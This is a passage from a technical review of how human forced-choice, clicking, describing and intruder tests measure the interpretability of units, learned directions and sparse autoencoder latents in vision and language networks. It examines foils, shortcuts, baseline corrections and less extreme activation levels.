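Even without a ceiling effect, minimal foils could hide differences between networks. If people get an equally good rough idea of what activates the units in all nine networks, scores against minimal foils will be similar, however much the networks differ in the details.

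However, a score of 80% leaves room for improvement. If d′ rose by 0.5 for every unit in a network, from the 1.2 that corresponds to 80%, the score would rise to about 88%, a difference that a study of this size could probably detect. Scores also varied widely between units within a network, so the test was evidently sensitive to some difference between them. Noise accounts for only part of this variation, because each unit's score is based on 30 answers and has a standard error of about seven points, while the spread in the pilot was twice that.

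The second argument is weaker than it looks, because each unit has its own foils. The lowest-ranked photographs for one channel may all show cats, while those for another have no obvious theme. Borowski and colleagues used contrasting pairs, such as dogs against humans or food against cats, to describe the channels that people had found easy. Such a channel may score high as much because of its lowest-ranked photographs as because of its highest-ranked ones. Differences between units therefore show that the test can detect differences in the whole trial, including the foils, but not necessarily differences in how well people understand what activates the unit.

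On balance, the ceiling is a poor reason to reject the 2023 result. Any improvements it hid would have to be confined to units that people already found easy, whereas researchers hoped that scaling would make units in general less ambiguous. The coarseness of the test is a better reason for caution. Scores fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme queries, but they did this for only two of the nine networks, so we don't know whether the other seven would have kept their rankings.

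### What a high score supports

A score of 92% against minimal foils supports the claim that people can distinguish the two ends of a unit's activation range when they have examples of both. This is notable because they scored near chance without the examples. Borowski and colleagues describe the task to a general audience in similar terms, saying that participants decide which of the two middle images looks more like the ones on the right.

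An image can look more like the reference images than the foil does without sharing the property that activates the unit. Borowski and colleagues were "often surprised that participants identified the correct image" and could not say why. If experts with access to the data cannot name what the participants used, the participants' score is not evidence that they could name it themselves.

*Don't trust your eyes* sets a more formal limit on what we can conclude from such experiments. According to its theory, a person can use feature visualizations to predict a particular unit correctly, but for every function the person predicts correctly, the same family of functions contains another that the person gets wrong. Success on the tested units is therefore evidence about those units, and about others only to the extent that we have reason to think they are similar. *Toward Understanding Visual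 Perception in Machines with Human Psychophysics* (2022), a doctoral thesis that evaluates feature visualizations with two different tasks, concludes that a claim has to match the experiment behind it.

### How later work revised the comparison

The most direct challenge to the nine-network comparison is that baseline scores differ between networks. Colin and colleagues ran their control with nearly uninformative references on two of the networks, and people scored 60% for ResNet-50 and 54% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. In the original study, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Relative to these baselines, the transformer has the larger gain, at 27 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

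The reversal is uncertain. Subtracting d′ values instead of percentages gives gains of about 1.1 for the transformer and 1.0 for ResNet-50, and the uncertainty in the baselines alone could close that gap. Still, the control shows that ResNet-50's original three-point lead is not evidence that it is easier to understand.

Colin and colleagues describe two studies from 2024 that qualify the finding that networks hardly differ in interpretability. In the first, Zimmermann, David Klindt and Brendel replaced the human judge with a measure of image similarity and traced most of the differences between models to a tail of very uninterpretable units. A random sample of 84 units may include few of those. In the second, Colin's own group found that testing single neurons can hide differences between networks, because superposition affects some networks more than others.

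Colin and colleagues then dropped the foil altogether. In one of their two new tasks, people study a feature's references, with heat maps showing where it is active, and then click where they expect it to be active in a new photograph. A score of 50 means the spot has average activation. Six vision transformers scored between 71 and 86, and the differences were highly significant. This doesn't prove that the foil had obscured such differences, because the researchers also changed the networks, replaced single units with latents from sparse autoencoders, and looked only at each network's final layers.

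The new results are consistent with part of the 2023 conclusion. ImageNet accuracy still did not predict how interpretable a network was, although a correlation across six networks would have to be very strong to reach significance. There is less evidence about size alone, because the study includes only one pair of conventionally trained transformers that differ mainly in size. The larger one scored higher on the clicking task, 86 to 80, but people's written descriptions fitted both models' features about equally well.

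## Right answers without understanding the feature

With a minimally activating foil, a worker can often pick the target without knowing what activates the unit. The worker can eliminate whichever query resembles the contrast panel, or sort the photographs by the kind of object they show without asking which part or pattern of the object matters. Nothing in the task discourages either shortcut. Zimmermann and colleagues deliberately suggested no strategy and showed the correct answer after every trial, so a worker who tried elimination could soon learn that it worked.

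A person can answer a trial correctly without understanding the feature. Colin and colleagues give an example from the standard test in which the contrast panel shows corn. Anyone can see that the unit is not a corn detector, which is enough to answer correctly, but it is much harder to say what the photographs on the other side have in common.

### Ruling out the foil

Colin and colleagues ran a control on ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32 that measures how well people do by elimination alone. They replaced the maximally activating images with uninformative ones from the middle of the unit's ranking, at rank 25,000 of 50,000. Their appendix indicates that the replaced images were the nine reference examples on the right. The target, the foil and the contrast panel stayed the same, so each trial still had a right answer, but participants had almost nothing except the contrast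 panel to help them find it.

The result is the baseline score people reach when the explanation is uninformative. It would be 50% if people could beat chance only by understanding the maximal images. On ResNet-50, 62 people scored 60.0% over 2,480 trials (95% interval 58.1% to 62.0%). On ViT-B/32, 46 people scored 53.6% over 1,840 trials (51.3% to 55.9%). Participants in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment scored close to chance without any references, so the scores above 50% probably come from the contrast panel, not from how the queries look.

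These intervals are too narrow because they treat every answer as independent, although each person gave 40 answers and many answers concern the same unit. Suppose the control covered about 80 units per network, as the group's other experiments with units did, and that units differed as much as in the 2023 pilot, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Each baseline would then have a standard error of about 1.7 points. The 6.4-point gap between the baselines would still be 2.7 standard errors, so elimination probably helps more on one network than on the other. The transformer's 3.6 points above chance would be only about two standard errors, which is weaker evidence that elimination helps on that network at all.

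Elimination accounts for a minority of the original scores' margin above chance. ResNet-50's 83% is 33 points above chance, and the control reproduces 10 of those points. For the transformer, it reproduces 3.6 of 30. Both shares are rough estimates. Someone who searches nine unrelated photographs for a theme may find a false one and choose by it, in which case the control understates the effect of elimination. But a worker in an ordinary trial who has seen what the maximal images share doesn't need to eliminate anything, and the control then overstates the effect.

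### Does the correction reverse the ranking?

Colin and colleagues subtract the baselines and conclude that the ranking of the two networks reverses. The transformer's reported gain of 27 points seems to come from the 53% baseline they gave in an earlier draft. With a baseline of 53.6%, the gain is 26.4 points.

Subtraction is only one way to correct for a baseline. The table applies four corrections to the same numbers.

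| Correction | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% (d′ 1.35) | 80% (d′ 1.19) | ResNet-50 |
| Subtract the baseline | 23.0 points | 26.4 points | ViT-B/32 |
| Correct for guessing | 0.575 | 0.569 | Neither |
| Subtract d′ | 0.99 | 1.06 | ViT-B/32, slightly |
| Subtract squared d′, take the root | 1.30 | 1.18 | ResNet-50 |

Subtracting the baseline assumes that the shortcut adds the same number of points to any score, which can't be true near the top of the scale. A network with a baseline of 60% can gain at most 40 points, while one with a baseline of 53.6% can gain up to 46.4, so subtraction favours the network with the lower baseline.

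The guessing correction rests on an all-or-nothing picture of the worker. On a share k of the trials, the worker knows the answer from the maximal images. On the rest, the worker falls back on the shortcut and is right with probability g, the measured baseline. The overall score is then

p = k + (1 − k)g, so k = (p − g)/(1 − g)

By this correction, workers knew the answer on 57.5% of ResNet-50 trials and 56.9% of transformer trials, which is a tie. The correction fails if workers combine a vague idea of the maximal images with a vague idea of the contrast panel, as many surely do.

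Subtracting d′ accounts for such combinations. It assumes that the worker adds the two impressions together, and that the mid-ranked images add as much noise to the decision as the maximal images did. The baselines correspond to a d′ of 0.36 for ResNet-50 and 0.13 for the transformer.

An ideal judge would do something else, and give each impression a weight that matches its reliability. If the two impressions have independent noise, their squared d′ values then add up:

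d′² (full trial) = d′² (maximal images) + d′² (contrast panel)

A weak cue adds little to such a judge's total, so removing it changes little, and ResNet-50 keeps its lead. We can't tell from these workers' answers which rule they followed, so the order of the two networks depends on an assumption about how people combine evidence.

Sampling error alone puts the reversal in doubt. The two gains differ by 3.4 points, and the standard error of that difference is between two and a little over three points, depending on the assumed variation between units.

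The scores and the baselines also come from different studies. The 2023 workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and judged photographs from ImageNet's training set. The control ranks 50,000 images, the size of the much smaller validation set, so its extremes are less extreme. Such differences can matter. In *Local vs Distributed Representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) had already repeated the standard test on ResNet-50 with nearly the same units, using validation images and participants recruited through Prolific. Their participants scored 78.8%, compared with 83% for the 2023 workers. Colin and colleagues reasonably treated this as a successful replication, but the 4.2-point difference is larger than the three-point lead in dispute. Replacing 83% with 78.8% would put the transformer ahead under every correction in the table, but that comparison would be no fairer, since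 the transformer's 80% still comes from the older study.

A fair test would give the original trials and the control trials to the same pool of people, using the same units and images. Colin and colleagues describe running both versions, but their comparison uses the uncorrected scores from 2023. Their control shows that the baseline can differ between networks by more than the scores do, but it doesn't establish the opposite ranking.

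### Sorting by category

The elimination control does not rule out the other shortcut. When a worker sees the maximal images and nearly all of them show dogs, the worker can correctly choose the query that shows a dog, even if the unit responds only to wet noses.

Colin and colleagues ran into this problem in the 2024 study, whose main purpose was to compare units with learned directions. They started with 80 units of ResNet-50 and took the 300 images that activated each unit most. They then used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates activations as sums of a few recurring patterns, to break the layer's activations on those images into ten directions. For each unit, they kept the direction that was most often the strongest. If a unit responds to both cars and cats, one direction should capture the cars and another the cats, and either should be easier to understand than the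 mixture.

Experiment I was the standard test with natural photographs. One group of people judged the units and another the directions, with 40 trials each. The reference examples came from the top 150 images and the contrast panel from the bottom 20. People scored 78.8% on units and 83.5% on directions.

Colin and colleagues found that participants could solve some trials from the image categories alone. In one trial, the contrast panel showed monkeys, and it was easier to infer that the unit had nothing to do with monkeys than to say what it did respond to. In Experiment II they therefore looked for contrast images of the same categories as the maximal references. They used the images' ImageNet labels, which are arranged in a hierarchy by WordNet, a database of English words. They searched the 400 least activating images for a set whose labels had the same distribution as those of the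 references. If they found none, they moved every label one step up the hierarchy and searched again, up to three steps, so that a tabby became a domestic cat, then a cat, then a feline. They dropped trials that still had no match, which removed only one feature completely from each condition.

Colin and colleagues do not say whether they matched the foil as well. In the 2024 description, the search returns ten images, one more than the panel needs, so the tenth may have been the foil. If they matched only the panel, the worker would see dogs on the left, dogs on the right, and a choice between a dog and a lorry. Elimination would be harder, because the lorry no longer resembles the contrast panel, but sorting by category would work as well as before. Only a matched foil, a dog that leaves the unit inactive, prevents sorting by category. Tests on protein models can apply the same idea by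 matching the intruder's amino acids to those of the genuine examples.

| | Units | Learned directions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment I, no matching | 78.8% ± 1.5 | 83.5% ± 1.4 | 4.7 points |
| Experiment II, matched categories | 76.2% ± 1.6 | 85.1% ± 1.4 | 8.9 points |

Directions did significantly better in both experiments. Their advantage nearly doubled when the categories matched, growing by 4.2 points, but we can't be confident that matching the categories increased it. In a regression that Colin and colleagues fitted to allow for variation between units, the growth is only about 1.5 standard errors (p = 0.13). The reported 95% intervals imply a standard error of about 1.5 points, which would make the growth 2.8 standard errors, but that calculation ignores the variation between units.

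More surprisingly, using matched contrast images and foils had little effect on the scores. Scores for units fell by 2.6 points, and those for directions rose slightly. If people had mostly been sorting by category, both should have fallen a good deal, so perhaps they relied on category less than the monkey example suggests. A matched panel may also help the worker, since nine images of dogs that don't activate the feature show that it doesn't respond to dogs in general. But the matching may have been too loose, and Colin and colleagues lean towards this explanation. After looking through the trials, they described the method as only partly successful.

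A simple calculation supports them. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs in each of 1,000 categories, so the 400 least activating images contain, on average, 0.4 photographs per category. When all the references for a unit come from one category, an exact match is practically impossible, and the search has to move up to broader categories. Three levels up, a hammer and a ballpoint pen are both "implements". The matching is therefore loosest for units that respond to a single category, and sorting by category works best for these same units. They are most common in the deepest layers, and scores for units in the last block of the network fell sharply in Experiment II. A tighter match might have lowered those scores further.

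Units and directions also had different foils, because each feature has its own ranking. Of the 2,900 images ranked for a direction, 2,500 strongly activated the unit it came from. If the unit mixes cars and cats, the foil for the car direction could be a cat, which is easy to reject, or a car that lacks the pattern, which is hard. The 4.7-point advantage for directions in Experiment I therefore reflects a change of foils as well as a change of feature. People still scored higher on directions (80.0%) than on units (74.1%) in Experiment III, where Colin and colleagues changed the references by combining photographs with synthetic images.

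*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to VGG16, an older convolutional network, with 481 participants in all. ResNet-50 was more interpretable than VGG16, but only when people judged learned directions. Colin and colleagues attribute this to ResNet-50's directions lining up less closely with its individual units, which makes each unit more likely to mix several patterns. A unit-by-unit test then penalizes ResNet-50 for spreading its features across units, even if the features themselves are clear.

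Colin and colleagues also became more cautious about what the score means. They call it visual coherence, or how strongly people see a set of images as belonging together, and regard it as a loose proxy for interpretability. People can group images correctly without being able to say why the images belong together.

### Tasks without a foil

After the elimination control, Colin and colleagues built two tasks without foils. In both, the explanation of a feature consists of a synthetic image, nine strongly activating photographs, and a heat map for each photograph, with no contrast panel. In the clicking task, people click where they expect the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the describing task, they write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence from one to five.

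The clicking score compares the heat at the clicked pixel with the heat elsewhere in the same photograph. Let p be the share of pixels that are no hotter than the clicked one, and m the share that are no hotter than the map's average. Then

score = 0.5 · p/m, if p < m

score = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

A click on the hottest pixel scores 1, and a click on a pixel of average heat scores 0.5. The second step is meant to put every feature on one scale with a common chance level, which the forced choice did not provide.

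It does not quite do so. The earlier draft states that random clicking scores 0.5 on average, and Colin, Oliver and Serre, in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, who report the clicks of 228 people separately, also list 50% as chance. But for a random click, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Clicks below the average heat then score 0.25 on average and those above it 0.75, which gives

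expected score = 0.75 − 0.5m

Random clicking scores 0.5 only when half the pixels are below average. If the heat map is one small hot spot and 80% of the pixels are below average, it scores 0.35, so chance is lowest for the most concentrated features. The error probably doesn't favour the higher-scoring models, because they also had more concentrated features.

Without an explanation, however, people would probably click on the main object rather than at random. Colin and colleagues chose features that mattered for the network's classification of a photograph, and such features are likely to be active on the object. A person who has understood nothing about the feature could therefore score well above 0.5. The remedy is to add a condition in which the explanation is missing or empty. Colin and colleagues did this for the forced choice but report no such condition for the clicking task.

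They tested six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from labelled images. The other four are foundation models, which are trained on broad data for many uses. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions. All but ViT-S are about the same size.

| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking score | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
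| Same clicks, other heat maps | 69.2 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 72.4 | 72.2 | 57.8 |
| Fit of descriptions to images | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement between descriptions | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

Every foundation model scored below ViT-B on clicking, on how well the descriptions fit and on how much they agreed. Confidence again did not reflect performance, as people were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest clicking score.

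The size of the gap depends on the heat maps used to score the clicks. Colin and colleagues made the original maps with RISE, a method that hides random parts of a photograph and records how the feature's activation changes. They then scored the same clicks against maps from another method, HSIC. ViT-B still scored highest and DINOv2 and SigLIP lowest, but ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 and CLIP shrank from more than six points to less than two, and both overtook ViT-S. The clicks therefore still support the claim that DINOv2 and SigLIP are harder to understand than ViT-B, but they are much weaker evidence that DINOv3 and CLIP are.

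A clicking trial still involves a contrast, because the worker chooses one region of the photograph over all the others. The difficulty depends on the picture. If the feature responds to feathers and the photograph shows a bird alone against the sky, a worker who thinks the feature is "bird" will still click close to the feathers. The task also uses only photographs that contain the feature, so it can't reveal the mistake that look-alike foils reveal, which is expecting the feature in many photographs where it is inactive.

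Colin and colleagues also collected too few answers per feature to score features individually. They spread 1,677 trials per model over 545 to 1,305 features, which gave each feature about one to three answers, compared with 30 per unit in the 2023 study. They chose this design because a pilot had suggested that testing more features gives a steadier average for the model than testing each feature more often. It suits a comparison of models, but testing whether one particular feature is understandable would need a different design.

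The describing task has a more basic problem with broad answers. Colin and colleagues score a description using CLIP, which places texts and images in a common space. They measure how close the description lies to small crops around the point where the feature activates most strongly in each of the nine photographs. A description paired with another feature's images scores 0.19 on average. The procedure never checks the description against images that do not activate the feature, so a description that fits far too many images loses little. The crops help somewhat. For one feature, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both scored 0.312 against whole photographs, but against crops the longer description led by 0.290 to 0.261. Even so, that lead is about as large as the whole range of scores across the six models, from 0.253 to 0.274.

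CLIP does the scoring and is also one of the six models being tested. Colin and colleagues repeated the scoring with six other programs of the same kind, and among the five models of equal size, ViT-B always came first and SigLIP last. The order is therefore unlikely to be due to some quirk of CLIP. Repeating the scoring doesn't solve the problem of broad descriptions, because all seven programs measure resemblance to activating images. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues argue that such similarity scores fail to measure whether a description is faithful to the feature, and propose adapting measures from research on language models.

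Measuring whether people describe a feature the same way avoids the comparison with images, but people can agree on a wrong description. If nine photographs show birds, most people will write "bird", whether the feature responds to birds, feathers or blue sky.

Across the six models, the clicking and describing scores correlate strongly (between 0.80 and 0.84 for each pair of measures). Colin and colleagues infer that the tasks capture a stable property of the models and not a quirk of either task. With only six models, the correlations are imprecise, and people saw the same photographs and heat maps in both tasks, so a misleading explanation would affect both scores. The agreement is still evidence that the clicking results don't only reflect how people click. Testing whether the descriptions are specific enough to predict when a feature stays inactive requires inputs that do not activate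 the feature.

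## Foils and targets with less extreme activations

Most inputs activate the feature weakly or moderately, between the extremes that the standard test uses. An experimenter can make a trial harder by taking the queries from these inputs. The activations alone set the difficulty, so nobody has to decide which images look alike.

### The percentile experiment

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues tested less extreme targets and foils on two of their nine networks, ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50, a similar network trained on 400 million captioned images. In the easy version, which gave the scores of about 80%, the target and foil came from opposite ends of each unit's activation ranking. In three harder versions, the target came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, and the foil from the 1st, 5th or 15th, respectively. The eighteen reference images came from the far ends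 of the ranking in every version.

With photographs as references, scores fell sharply when the queries first moved to the 99th percentile, and fell further as the queries became less extreme. Zimmermann and colleagues plot the averages but don't give the percentages. On their project page, they write that interpretability "breaks down dramatically as the task is made harder". With synthetic references, which they tried only on ResNet-50, scores fell almost to chance. They attribute this drop to the small first step, but their plot labels the condition "hard", which elsewhere means the 95th percentile, so the queries could have come from either the 99th or the 95th percentile.

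Readers can look for exact percentages in *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), the released dataset of individual answers. Its first version has about 69,000 answers that passed the quality checks, compared with 76,000 in the paper, so it is worth checking that the version used includes the harder trials.

Because of an oversight, only 63 of the 80 units appeared at every level. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the analysis on those 63 and again found a rapid decline.

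Nearly every unit became harder to interpret, but a unit's score on the easy level was a poor predictor of how far its score would drop. Some units that people had found clear at the extremes became obscure, while others remained fairly clear. The easy score is therefore a poor guide to which units people understand over a wider range of activations. But noise explains part of the change in ranking. If the harder levels also had 30 answers per unit, a score near 60% has a standard error of about nine points, which is enough to change the order of units that are similarly interpretable.

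### How large a fall should we expect?

Zimmermann and colleagues describe the 99th percentile as only slightly more difficult, but it is at about rank 12,800 of 1.28 million photographs, whereas the easy targets came from about rank 190. The two queries are much closer in activation than in the easy task, so scores should fall even if people understand the unit equally well at every level.

We can roughly estimate the size of this effect by assuming that the evidence for a query rises in proportion to its activation. d′ then shrinks in proportion to the gap in activation between target and foil. The table starts from ResNet-50's 83% and assumes that activations follow either a normal distribution or a double exponential distribution, which has more very high and very low values.

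| Queries | Gap, normal | Expected score | Gap, double exponential | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremes | 100% | 83% | 100% | 83% |
| 99th and 1st percentile | 64% | 73% | 48% | 68% |
| 95th and 5th | 45% | 67% | 28% | 61% |
| 85th and 15th | 29% | 61% | 15% | 56% |

We would therefore expect a drop of 10 to 15 points at the first step even if people's understanding did not break down at all. Only a larger drop would be evidence that it did. Similarly, a condition with synthetic references that starts at 65% should fall to between 57% and 60% at the first step, which is already close to chance.

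The assumption of proportionality is crude, but people do seem to respond to the gap in activation. Zimmermann and colleagues used two altered copies of one photograph as queries in their 2021 study, and found that accuracy tended to rise with the difference in activation between the copies. Experimenters also don't have to guess the shape of the distribution, because every unit's activations are recorded and can replace both columns of the table.

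### Was it the target or the foil?

The experiment changed the target and the foil together, so its result can't be attributed to the foil alone. A target from the 99th percentile may show the unit's preferred pattern small, partly hidden or not at all. A foil from the 1st percentile may no longer resemble the contrast panel, which stayed at the very bottom of the ranking, in which case the worker can't find the answer by elimination. Colin and colleagues estimated from a control on ResNet-50 that elimination accounted for about 10 of the 33 points above chance, so losing it could explain a good part of the drop.

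Separating the effect of the targets from that of the foils requires four conditions, which pair each kind of target with each kind of foil. Zimmermann and colleagues ran two of them. The example below uses invented numbers to show why the other two matter.

| Target | Foil | Score if the target matters more | Score if the foil matters more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top extreme | Bottom extreme | 83% | 83% |
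| Top extreme | 1st percentile | 81% | 73% |
| 99th percentile | Bottom extreme | 73% | 81% |
| 99th percentile | 1st percentile | 70% | 70% |

The third and fourth columns have the same values in the first and last rows, which are the rows we have data for. In the third column, moving the target lowers d′ by 0.5 and moving the foil lowers it by 0.1. In the fourth column, the reverse is true. The simple model adds the two reductions together. If d′ in the last row were much lower than the sum implies, each change would be increasing the effect of the other, perhaps because a worker can cope with a weak target or an unfamiliar foil but not with both.

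All four conditions should use the same units, so that differences between units cancel. The two missing conditions would cost about $350 per network before platform fees and payments to workers who fail the checks, assuming 63 workers per condition and the $2.79 that Zimmermann and colleagues paid each worker. Repeating all four conditions without the contrast panel would show how much of the foil's effect comes from elimination.

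Klindt and colleagues replaced the worker with a rule that picks whichever query is most similar to any of the nine strongly activating images. The rule does not use a contrast panel, so it cannot choose by elimination. Its accuracy still fell as the queries became less extreme, for both single neurons and learned directions, whether it measured similarity by colour, perceptual structure or category. The loss of the elimination shortcut is therefore probably not the only reason that less extreme queries are harder. The directions scored higher than the neurons at every difficulty, which is some evidence that harder queries need not overturn a comparison between kinds of feature.

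### Is the harder test fair?

Zimmermann and colleagues raise the objection to their own experiment that a unit might behave one way at the top of its activation range and another way lower down. The references would then show the first behaviour and the target the second, so the worker would have no good way to find the answer. They argue that such a unit's activation distribution should have a separate small peak at the top, but the distributions they plotted have a single peak and taper off smoothly. They therefore expect a unit to behave similarly on the harder and easier queries, which lie under the same peak.

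The evidence for the single peak is weak, since the plots cover 15 randomly chosen units of GoogLeNet and the harder trials used two other networks. Even a complete set of plots would not show whether there are one or two behaviours, because two behaviours can together produce a distribution with one peak.

Suppose a unit's activations are normally distributed with mean 0 for 99% of photographs and mean 3 for the other 1%, which are all pictures of dogs. Both distributions have standard deviation 1. The combined distribution has a single peak and a smooth tail. But dogs make up practically all of the top 200 photographs, about a quarter of those at the 99th percentile, and about 2% of those at the 95th. If a worker studies nine pictures of dogs and the target comes from the 95th percentile, the target will almost never be a dog. This is the situation the objection describes, and it is not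 visible in the plot.

Studies suggest that a feature can respond to different concepts at different activation levels. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided the activations of vision units into five ranges and searched for the combination of labelled concepts that best matched each range. One unit of ResNet-18 matched streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Another matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. La Rosa and colleagues also inspected 128 units by hand and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range, whereas an earlier study had put the figure at 31% for the highest activations alone.

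They warn that these counts are subjective, and a unit with five labels has more chances to look inconsistent than a unit with one. Their ranges also describe activation at single positions in a picture, while the forced-choice test averages over the whole picture. Still, in the network whose activations cannot go below zero, 93% of the labels for the lowest range were of the kind that the method also gives to untrained networks, such as "black or blue or grey". This matters for mid-range queries because at that level there may be no pattern for a worker to learn.

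Language models show a similar layering. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) recorded how single neurons respond to texts on different topics and found that each topic produces its own roughly bell-shaped band of activations. For the neurons most strongly tied to a topic, the bands overlapped little. One neuron in a Llama model responded to science and technology news. Plain stories about computer chips fell near the middle of its band, and stories that mixed in business, such as subscription plans, fell near the upper edge. Disabling a neuron only within one topic's band did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other topics than disabling it entirely, so the bands matter to the model's output. Several overlapping bands can easily add up to one smooth peak.

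The harder test is fair if the claim is that nine top images explain a unit. Those images should then let people predict the unit's behaviour at the 95th percentile, and a second behaviour at lower activations counts against the explanation. The test is unfair if the claim is that people can't understand the unit, because they might do well with references from the same activation range as the target. Testing that claim requires such references.

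### References and targets from the same level

In the intruder test that Paulo and Belrose built for latents, the four activating texts in a trial come from the same decile (a tenth of the activation range) and serve as both references and targets. The foil comes from the same source for every decile, so a difference in scores between deciles reflects the activating texts.

Two researchers tested 56 latents from sparse autoencoders trained on four layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. Each text was 32 tokens long, and the researchers judged the trials themselves without knowing which activation decile they were looking at. They found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and averaged 78% in the highest deciles. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for one in seven.

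A score of 65% with five options implies a d′ of about 1.5 by the five-option formula, which would give a score of roughly 86% with two options.

Accuracy fell by up to 20 points from the highest decile to the lowest but stayed well above chance. The clearest latents scored above 75% even in their lowest deciles, so weak activations are not always meaningless. The foils came from the same source at every decile, so this is decent evidence that weaker targets alone make a test harder, at least for latents in a small language model. A latent's average score therefore depends partly on which deciles its activations occupy. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* uses the same test with six trials per occupied decile. Its latents had between 24 and 54 trials, so their scores average over anywhere from four to nine deciles.

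Paulo and Belrose also gave the trials to language models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 judged 50 trials per latent, and its scores had a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. The next table gives Pearson correlations with the human scores on the same 56 latents, for several judges and other ways of scoring latents.

| Judge or method | Correlation with human intruder scores |
|---|---|
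| Claude Sonnet 3.5, intruder test | 0.84 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0, intruder test | 0.83 |
| QwQ 32b, intruder test | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70b, intruder test | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8b, intruder test | 0.64 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Detection scoring | 0.50 |
| Example embedding | 0.48 |

The last method embeds each text with a very small model and checks whether a query lies closer to texts of its own kind than to the others. It is fast, but its AUROC was mostly close to 0.5. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the small model attends to the whole text and misses the token that activates the latent.

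The agreement between people and the larger models is high, considering how noisy the human scores are. With 10 to 20 trials per latent, a human score of 65% has a standard error of about 12 points, so even a perfect substitute for a person would have a correlation below 1. On a set of 40 latents with only three to five trials each, the two human judges correlated at 0.87 with each other, and Claude correlated at 0.86 with one of them and 0.69 with the other. However, correlation doesn't measure whether scores are at the same level. People mostly scored higher than the model, so a 50% score from a model is not equivalent to a 50% score from a person. Both human judges were also researchers who study sparse autoencoders, so they don't represent ordinary readers.

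### An intruder that activates the same latent

Paulo and Belrose then changed the foil so that all five texts activated the latent, but the intruder came from a different activation decile than the other four. Llama 3.1 70b judged this version, with no human participants.

The expected results for two simple kinds of latent were worked out in advance. If a latent stands for one concept that is either present or absent, the strength of its activation carries no meaning, and the judge should score about 20% for every pair of deciles. If a latent measures a degree, as a "politeness" latent might, neighbouring deciles should be hard to tell apart and distant ones easier. Swapping the target's decile with the foils' shouldn't change the score in that case, because one very polite text among four mildly polite ones stands out as much as one mildly polite text among four very polite ones.

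Neither pattern appeared. Llama's accuracy was highest, at 51%, when four texts came from the highest decile and the intruder from the lowest. This was lower than its accuracy against intruders that did not activate the latent, so a weakly active intruder is harder to spot than an inactive one when the activation level of the other four texts is held fixed. When the four texts came from a low decile, Llama almost never beat chance, whatever the intruder. It scored about 13%, clearly below chance, when a strongly activating intruder was placed among weakly activating texts.

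Both numbers would make sense if the strong texts were all much alike and the weak ones were scattered widely around them. A weak text among four strong ones would then be the furthest from the rest, so the judge would find it. A strong text among four weak ones would sit near the middle of the group, so the judge would pick one of the weak texts instead. In the simplest case, the texts vary along a single dimension, the strong ones are all at the same point, and each weak text is equally likely to fall on either side of it. The strong intruder can then be the odd one out only if all four weak texts fall on the same side, which happens one time in eight. The close match to the observed 13% is a coincidence, but strong intruders should also be harder to find than weak ones in more general cases.

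*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a latent that fits this account. The latent comes from a transcoder trained on the same small language model. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a component's output from its input. In the top seven deciles the latent is active inside the documentation strings of Python code, and in the lower ones it is active in all sorts of contexts. A recipe or a news story would be easy to spot among four texts from the top deciles, but a piece of Python would not stand out among four from the bottom, because those texts would have nothing in common.

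Llama could often tell the levels apart, so most of these latents can't be both binary and devoted to one concept. The result is weaker evidence against latents that measure a degree, because an average over many latents can hide a few good scales, and Llama may have missed gradations that a person would notice. In some other networks, the level clearly has a meaning. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a node in a bracket-counting network that takes three distinct values, for text outside any list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list. The activations of other nodes grow steadily through a text, which lets the network attend more to recent tokens. A full explanation of such features has to cover why they are as active as they are, and a foil from another level would test this well.

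Quirke and colleagues tried to remove the problem by forcing every latent to be either 0 or 1. The average latent became easier to interpret, but the reconstruction got worse. More latents also became active very often, in one case on more than half of all tokens, and these were hard to interpret. When scores were weighted by how often each latent is active, ordinary latents scored slightly higher. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the information in weak activations had moved into these very frequent latents. If so, weak activations carry information in the original autoencoders, and a test that samples only the strongest activations will miss it. A binary latent has no weakly activating texts, so a harder foil for it has to differ in content.

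## Near-miss foils made by changing the input

An experimenter can make a foil that differs in content by editing an input that activates the feature. For example, both queries can be copies of one photograph of a dog, with a different part hidden in each. The judge can't choose between them by looking for a dog, and has to predict which hidden part matters more to the activation. This prevents the grouping by category that Colin and colleagues observed with minimal foils.

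Editing an image also gives better evidence about what causes a unit to activate. Two different photographs differ in many ways, any of which might explain why one activates the unit more. If an experimenter changes a single region and the activation falls, that change must have caused the fall. Someone who understands what drives the unit should be able to predict this result.

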